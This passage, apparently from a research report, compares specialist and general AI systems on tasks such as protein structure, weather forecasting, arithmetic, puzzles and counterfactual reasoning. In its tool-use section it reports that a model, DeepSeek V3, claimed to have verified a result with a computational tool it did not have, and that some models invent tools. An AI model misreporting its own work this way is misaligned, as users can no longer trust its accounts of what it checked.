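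Such training can also make a model worse at other things. Liu, Shi and colleagues built Calpha from another Qwen model, a protein encoder and SimpleFold's final stage. It scored 0.808 on FoldBench, but its accuracy on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Passing the protein through the language model did not improve the predictions over connecting the encoder directly to SimpleFold's final stage. A general model can instead call a folding program, which gives the user a good structure without this training.

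### Weather forecasting and medical imaging

In weather forecasting, specialist neural networks now compete mainly with physical simulations. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in *Nature* in December 2024, produces an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is. It was more accurate than the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), long the leading physical system, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. One 15-day forecast took eight minutes on a single Google AI chip. In November 2025 Google introduced WeatherNext 2, which it said was eight times faster than its predecessor and more accurate on 99.9% of variables and forecast times. ECMWF put its own neural network, AIFS, into daily operation alongside its physical model in February 2025. It reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some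 measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. These networks still depend indirectly on physics, because they learned from decades of past weather that physical models helped reconstruct from observations.

The best evidence in medical imaging comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists using a specialist program or by radiologists alone, normally two per scan. The program rated each scan for risk. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The false-positive rate was almost the same (1.5% against 1.4%), and radiologists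 did 44% fewer readings. The trial only tested the program with radiologists, so we can't infer from it how well the program would do without them.

The evidence on general models in radiology is thinner, and it goes out of date quickly. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult cases to doctors and general models. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Two months later the same group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of the trainees. Diagnosing unusual cases is a very different task from finding a few cancers among thousands of mostly healthy women, so the results do not settle whether a current general model could replace the specialist program in screening.

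### Programming, mathematics and finance

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) compared a contest specialist with a more general successor on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students write programs to solve six hard problems. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and entrants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training in programming. The model wrote 10,000 solutions for each subtask. A selection procedure that people had designed for the contest then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose which solutions to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. It exceeded the gold threshold only when the researchers later allowed it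 10,000 submissions per problem.

An early version of o3 then attempted the same six problems. It received each problem whole, wrote 1,000 solutions and used a much simpler rule to pick 50. It scored 396, above the gold threshold. It sometimes wrote a slow but simple program on its own and used the output to check a faster one, which was part of what the hand-designed procedure had done for o1-ioi.

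The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was also newer and trained with more reinforcement learning. But it does show that a procedure designed for one contest can lose its value within months, once a better general model comes out. Such procedures remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with their own system for grouping, ranking and submitting its solutions, and reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems.

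Mathematics followed the same pattern over about two years. In July 2024 two specialist systems from DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and had learned by trying to prove millions of statements. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

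A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold that year. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Both were experimental versions with extra training in reasoning, but neither was a separate program for olympiad problems like AlphaProof.

In 2026, general models solved major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model had helped with some of them and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The formal tools that AlphaProof relied on are still useful, because a general model can write a proof in Lean and have a computer check it.

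Finance is an older and simpler case. In March 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model. About half of its training text came from the company's financial documents and the rest from general sources. GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. On a test of multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. Reading a company report mostly takes ordinary language and arithmetic, so GPT-4's broader ability helped more than Bloomberg's documents did.

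### What separates the two lists

Which kind of system leads might depend on whether the work can be done in text, whether there is a large labelled dataset or a simulator to learn from, and how long each answer can take and how much it can cost.

| Task | Leader | Can the work be done in text? | Source of training signals | Limit on time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Specialist | Hardly: the answer is a set of coordinates | Measured structures | Seconds per protein, for millions of proteins |
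| Weather | Specialist | No: the data are global grids | Decades of reconstructed weather | Minutes, several times a day |
| Breast screening | Specialist, on current evidence | No: the data are images | Scans with known outcomes | Low cost per scan |
| Programming contests | General model | Yes | Tests that run the code | Hours per contest |
| Mathematics | General model | Yes | Known answers and proof checkers | Hours or days per problem |
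| Financial text | General model | Yes | Some labelled documents | Loose |

The text condition matches the lists best. GenCast, for example, divides the globe into about a million grid points and predicts more than 80 values at each one. A 15-day forecast has 30 time steps, which makes about 2.5 billion numbers. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need more than nine months to produce them, far longer than the period the forecast covers. Protein structures are much smaller, and the general models could easily write out the coordinates, but they got them wrong because people have written very little that explains, residue by residue, why a particular sequence takes a particular shape.

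Programming and mathematics also have good sources of feedback, so having a large dataset or simulator does not distinguish the fields where specialists lead from those where general models have overtaken them. Such a source makes a strong specialist possible, but if the task is in text, developers can train a general model on the same feedback. The archive of protein structures has so far helped specialists much more than general models, since using it well usually means adding new parts to a language model, as in RumiFold and Calpha.

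Limits on time and cost matter most when people need a great many answers. ESMFold2 takes 15.8 seconds on one chip to predict the structure of a protein with 1,024 residues, or about 5,500 such proteins a day. Biohub used it to produce an atlas that greatly enlarges the known protein universe (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). A general model that reasoned for several minutes about each protein would be a poor choice for that job even if it were equally accurate, whereas a mathematician with one open problem would happily wait for days. Time limits also matter in chess. Its moves are easy to write as text, but specialist engines still beat general models, partly because they can examine so many positions in the time available.

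### Protein design fits badly

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) described general models that use reasoning and ordinary code to design new proteins with a desired shape or function. By all three conditions, though, specialists should lead in this field too, because the work is three-dimensional, thousands of known structures are available for training, and specialist programs can produce candidates with little computation.

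On a benchmark for building new proteins around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a well-known specialist from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), listed a more surprising result in docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. GPT-6.2 got 93% right, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. However, DiffDock-L dates from early 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models may have memorized answers to some of the benchmarks.

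Laboratory tests are less open to that objection, and the general model did less well in them. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. More than half of those successes were on a single target. The original RFdiffusion paper had reported 19%, although for different targets. In 2025, BindCraft's developers reported that their newer specialist program had success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. GPT-6.2's result also relied on specialist programs, which supplied the amino acid sequences for its shapes and helped choose which designs to test.

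The models did better at changing proteins that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to the target. This is easier than designing a new protein, since the rest of the antibody stays the same.

General models can also sometimes tell what a protein does from its sequence. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) described leading models that could find known functional regions and spot when a protein had lost residues it needs to drive a chemical reaction. The study did not compare them with specialists. Smaller models may be much worse at this. When Lu and colleagues gave protein sequences as text to the untrained Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.110 at predicting the proteins' functions, while a specialist scored 0.666 and RumiFold scored 0.683.

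The same OpenAI models that did well at design were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, in line with the near-random scores in the coordinate test. This is probably because design problems have many acceptable answers. A model can choose a rough shape, write a program to work out the geometry, check the result and try again. In docking, it already has the protein's structure and can search for a position where the molecule fits. Predicting a natural protein's structure has essentially one right answer, and finding it depends on statistical patterns across millions of sequences, which are hard to replace with general knowledge and a short program. General models therefore seem to do better when they can reason their way to an answer in words and code, even if the answer is a three-dimensional object.

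## If a model calls a tool, does it have the skill?

A general model that loses badly to Stockfish could beat any grandmaster if its developer let it use Stockfish to choose every move. Its opponents would face superhuman play, even though the model itself would be no better at chess. The answer to whether it has the skill depends on whether we mean the model alone or the whole system, including the tools and the software that connects them. The model's native skill matters most when no suitable tool is available. When a suitable tool is available, the result also depends on whether the model uses it at the right time and notices when the tool's output is wrong.

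### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a model's request for an outside program to do part of the work. Suppose a user asks for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and the model can run short Python programs.

1. The developer has already put a description of the tool into the model's input, with its name, its purpose and the information it needs. The model has to recognise that this question calls for exact arithmetic. It could also just start writing digits.
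2. The model writes a request in a fixed format. In the tests in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), for example, a request gives the name of the tool and its inputs between two markers. Here the input would be the line "print(987654321 * 123456789)".
3. Ordinary software detects the request, pauses the model and runs the line.
4. The software adds the result, 121932631112635269, to the text the model is working from.
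5. The model continues writing and copies the number into its answer.

Python does the multiplication, and its arithmetic is exact. The model only has to identify multiplication as the right operation, write it correctly in Python and copy 18 digits, but it can still make a mistake at any of these steps.

Some tools are not exact. Ordinary numbers in JavaScript, another programming language, are reliable only to about 16 digits, so the same multiplication there gives 121932631112635260. A person can see that this is wrong without redoing the calculation, because the last digits of the two numbers are 1 and 9, so the product must end in 9.

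This error affected a real test. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check of 67 language models, reported in May 2025 that no model had solved this product. But JavaScript had rounded the test's reference answer, so the test would have marked the right answer wrong. After the author fixed the error in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got the product right five times out of five.

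### Arithmetic with and without tools

The best current models rarely need a tool to multiply. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*) gave ten language models 220 arithmetic problems, 20 at each length, where length is the number of digits in each of the two numbers. The models received only the question, and the larger ones could write up to 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) for their working and answer. The table shows how many problems out of 20 some of the models got right.

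| Model | 10-digit products | 15-digit products | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

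Most of Gemini's failures on the longest sums came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were complete answers that looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

Models from 2025 were much weaker. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested several of them on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. They often misaligned the two numbers by a few places, or carried a 1 when a column added up to 9. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code tool, which usually wrote a short Python program. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not call the tool or copied the result wrongly.

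Multiplication was harder still. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found that accuracy often approached zero on problems harder than, roughly, multiplying two five-digit numbers with no zeros. The models received the same problems as text, images and speech, and they read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came from the calculation.

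Much of the recent progress depends on models writing out intermediate steps. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models that had to answer almost immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right. Its wrong answers across the whole test were off by an average of 1.1%, so it could estimate the size of a product well even when it got some digits wrong.

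*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that the models of the time used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to work out one calculation in writing, whereas the Python request above takes a few dozen. A developer might therefore prefer a tool even for a model that can do the calculation without one.

Training can also supply some of the missing skill. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, researchers trained small networks in the standard way to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, but accuracy stayed below 1%. The networks had not learned to store intermediate results and retrieve them for later digits. One addition to the training raised a two-layer network's accuracy to 99%.

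### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known test of models without tools came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
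- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A program checked every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight and was soon almost zero. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the training data contained few examples of the larger River Crossing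 puzzles.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to write out the solution for at most 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. The reply also pointed out that the test counted models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that has no solution.

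The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable was correct, and Apple's researchers removed those sizes from a revised version. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Output limits explain less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi, because the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar collapse at seven or eight disks in tests where no answer was cut off.

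But accuracy can collapse sharply without a sudden loss of understanding. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve the puzzle with eight disks in 77% of attempts (0.999^255) but with twelve disks in less than 2% (0.999^4095). This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

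Lawsen then asked models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Another follow-up, *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), trained models to use outside tools while solving problems. With a tool for searching their own notes, some could trace the logic of networks with 1,000 nodes, far larger than the networks they were trained on.

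Later models do better, at least with help. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the solution method and had an outer program ask for one move at a time, supplying only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, low enough for a vote among repeated answers to remove most mistakes. Voting worked less well on Checker Jumping because a model could keep giving the same wrong answer to a hard position. When the outer program also made GPT-5.2 predict eight moves ahead and compared overlapping predictions, the model solved the puzzle with 17 checkers a side (323 moves) in 80% of runs. The performance of the 2025 models, working alone, had collapsed at about four a side (24 moves).

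No one seems to have published the same test for the models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Mohsenvand's long sums, which also consist of many easy steps in a row. GPT-6.1 Sol made errors in only three of its 40 longest sums, which had about 26,000 columns in total. So the collapse of 2025 probably didn't reflect a permanent limit on what language models can do without tools.

### Having a skill, using a tool and building one

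A model has a skill if it can do the task by itself. It uses a tool if it hands the task to an existing program, and builds a tool if it writes a program that can do the task. A model can have one of these abilities without another. The models that failed to list the moves for eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle could write a program that listed them for 15.

Some systems fall in between, such as Queen, the language model with part of a chess engine built in, and Mohsenvand's Sketchpad. Sketchpad uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model in the last row of the table, which solved 23 of the 220 problems by itself. Mohsenvand trained it to do one small step of a written calculation at a time, such as adding two digits and a carry. An ordinary program sets out the numbers and moves from step to step, but the model produces every digit of the result. Together they solved all 220 problems. The model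 can encounter only 2,446 different steps, so Mohsenvand checked them all and proved that the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length. The model does all the arithmetic, but it could not finish a long multiplication without the program to keep track of the steps.

Writing the Tower of Hanoi program is easy because the method is famous and short. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) sets a much harder programming task. Each model had one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. A bot has to gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. The model started with a skeleton bot that could only mine, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a program for analysing maps. It had no internet access, but it could play practice games against other bots and read reports of those games.

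Each model wrote five bots in separate runs. Each final bot played 18 games against each of the ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed some way behind GPT-6.1 Sol in the overall ranking, but won between 37% and 39% of their games against all 13 opponents. Their bots could therefore play the game, though far below the top level.

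The models that practised most against strong opponents generally did best. GPT-6 Astra started playing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing, but some weaker models rarely or never played them. To build a good tool for this task, a model has to find out what its bot is bad at as well as write the code.

The 7% figure applies to one hour of work, and the programmers who wrote bots by hand had no such limit. McPheeters (2026) wrote in the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* that leading models now gain considerably from working for longer than an hour, and planned tests with more time. A longer test could narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

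### Does delegation hide missing understanding?

Shojaee and colleagues argued that a model can solve a problem with a tool and still lack the skill. They compared the model to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software can do them instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. They also cited John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. On this view, a tool raises the model's score without improving its reasoning, and the weakness should reappear when no tool fits the task or when a tool returns something wrong.

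The opposing view is that a system should be judged by its effects. An engineer who uses a calculator still designs a bridge that stands, and we don't usually say that the calculator designed it. Similarly, a harmful plan that succeeds is no less harmful to its victim because a tool did part of the work. If this view is right, tests of the model with its tools should predict the system's results better than tests of the model alone, and a weakness that a reliable tool covers should rarely matter in practice.

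Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more ambitious argument in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined two people who want to visit a museum. Inga recalls the address from memory, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook where he writes everything he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked. They argued more generally that a process we would count as part of thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

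They did not extend this to every object a person uses. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. A calculator might meet similar conditions for a model if it is available in every conversation, but not if the developer adds it for a single test. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. The practical case for testing whole systems does not depend on who is right, because a model and its calculator produce the same answers either way.

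Trusting tools as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook is also unsafe. If someone copied a wrong address into the notebook, Otto would go to the wrong street. A model that trusted its tools in the same way would report the JavaScript product that ends in 0.

The evidence is mixed. Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Lawsen's trials suggest that such a model can at least write simple code, and the StarCraft bots show that later models can write working programs for a complicated game. How well a model carries out steps itself is therefore a poor guide to what programs it can write.

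The worry about hidden weaknesses has more support when models must choose tools and use their results. Mohsenvand trained a second version of the small model to decide when to call Sketchpad. This version called it in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, compared with 80.9% for the original model after seeing four examples. Yet on 1,069 new school word problems, the trained version got 49.1% right and the original 54.9%. The training had damaged its ability to reason through several steps, and exact arithmetic could not make up for that. On the 619 problems where the trained version called the tool, it solved 327, while the original solved 368 of them without it.

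Larger models show related faults. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models relied too heavily on the results. Their reasoning was shallower, and it became less coherent as they made more calls. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that could call tools to inspect images, to see whether the returned evidence affected their answers. Some models ignored what a tool returned, while others used the evidence but planned their calls badly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of well-judged uses.

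Models can also make mistakes when they have no suitable tool. *The Reasoning Trap* tested models with either no tool or one that did not fit the task, and found that training them to reason better made them more likely to invent or misuse tools. In the informal multiplication test, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked a result with a "reliable computational tool", though it had none.

These studies cover few of the newest models, and models' arithmetic improved so much in the past year that their tool use may have improved too. But the studies suggest that testing a model with working tools is not enough. Developers can also take a tool away, offer an irrelevant one, or make it return a wrong answer, and see what the model does. The model's own skill is useful in these cases even if it normally delegates the work, because a model that knows some multiplication has a way to tell when a product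 can't end in 0.

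## How far does competence swing between tasks that look alike?

Researchers have often found general models doing well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. These cases bear on the narrowness view's third claim, that success on one task does not predict success on a similar one. The largest drops were in models from 2023 and 2024, and some of these drops shrink when researchers use better statistics or clearer prompts.

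### Consultants with and without GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Their 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave the jagged frontier its name. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

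About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's range. For example, they had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market, then plan and write the material for its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier test gained the most.

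The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

Both kinds of work are normal for a consultant, and many of those using GPT-4 evidently did not notice that it was misleading them. But the researchers had designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The drop therefore measures how much worse people do when they rely on a model that fails, but not how often such failures occur in a consultant's normal work. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a newer model might well read the interviews correctly.

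### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

A more direct way to test a model is to take a problem it can solve, change something that should make little difference, and measure how far its accuracy falls. This also helps when test data has leaked, since a model that saw the questions and answers in training can score well from memory. The Yale Review's essay gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

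In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made a harder set by adding conditions that affect the answer, and another set by adding a statement that sounds relevant but isn't.

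In one of these problems, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than usual. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the 25 models solved.

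| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models, but 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on most sets of new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a hint that the originals had leaked into training data. They concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from training and could not reason logically.

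Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the experiment with 20 of the same models, all small enough to download and run. Using a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in only eight of the 20. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

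The wording of the prompt mattered too. Each prompt began with eight worked examples, and Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four other formats, two in ordinary English and two in Python. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new formats. But Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply with the English formats, and it often gave no answer.

A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably. But the re-analysis undermines the general conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from the new numbers.

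Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant statements, so their work does not affect those results. Adding such statements made GPT-4o's accuracy 32 points lower than on the versions with only new names and numbers, far too much to be chance. But some of the problems may not be fair. o1-preview was plainly wrong on one in which Liam buys school supplies at stated prices and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person could reasonably think the condition was there for a purpose, since school problems rarely mention anything that doesn't matter.

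Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to be confused by new names, but nobody gave these problems to a group of people for comparison. Some pupils would surely wrongly subtract the five kiwis.

No one seems to have published results on the irrelevant statements for the leading models of late 2026. In the original study, o1-preview lost about 15 points and GPT-4o lost 32, so training models to reason at length may already have helped by 2024. Researchers have also tried many other alterations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists tests that enlarge the numbers or change the order of independent premises. Reordering the premises lowered accuracy on deductive reasoning by more than 30%, although their order makes no logical difference.

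### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A larger change is to keep the task and alter one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), testing GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks. They reasoned that a model with a general method for addition should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column that reaches nine carries a 1 to the next. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

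These are some of the results for GPT-4 when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Accuracy with usual rule | Accuracy with altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether four opening chess moves are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
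| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a different rule | 100% | 61.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

In the chess task, half of the openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing.

A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9 or where the knights now stand. GPT-4 got 90% of the counting questions and all the chess questions right, so in most cases it could state the rule but not apply it reliably.

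Better prompts closed much of the gap in arithmetic. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The original 38.6% is therefore hard to treat as the limit of what GPT-4 could do, though a person who understood carrying would probably not need 16 examples. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key may have to recall it in the usual key first. Wu and colleagues expected that people would also do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time, though they did not test this.

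GPT-4 generally did better when the altered rules were common in the real world. It scored 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 56.5% in base 11. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how often it had seen that version of a task. Yet most of its scores on the altered tasks were well above chance, which memory of the usual versions could not explain. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

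Small models still showed the same weakness in 2025. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning had to solve problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% in one with 3 billion. The models tended to apply the familiar rule instead.

The closest test of leading models from 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), shows a different pattern. It asked three models to work out rules and make predictions for worlds with altered physical laws. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Claude failed both times at the second of three stages, while Gemini's four failed trials all included a failure at the first stage. GPT-5.5 got the content right in every trial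 but failed three because its set of rules was too long, repetitive or poorly connected.

GPT-5.5 therefore failed at organising the rules, and nothing in its failures suggests that it confused the altered world with the real one. The researchers also checked 45 predictions for any that had the right direction but used a ratio from ordinary physics, and found none. With only 15 trials, the ranking of the three models means little, but the newer models seem much less prone to revert to the familiar version of a task.

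### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often ask for a definition to check whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake both when defining haikus and when writing them. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, it may answer those questions correctly without understanding it. The paper calls these cases "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

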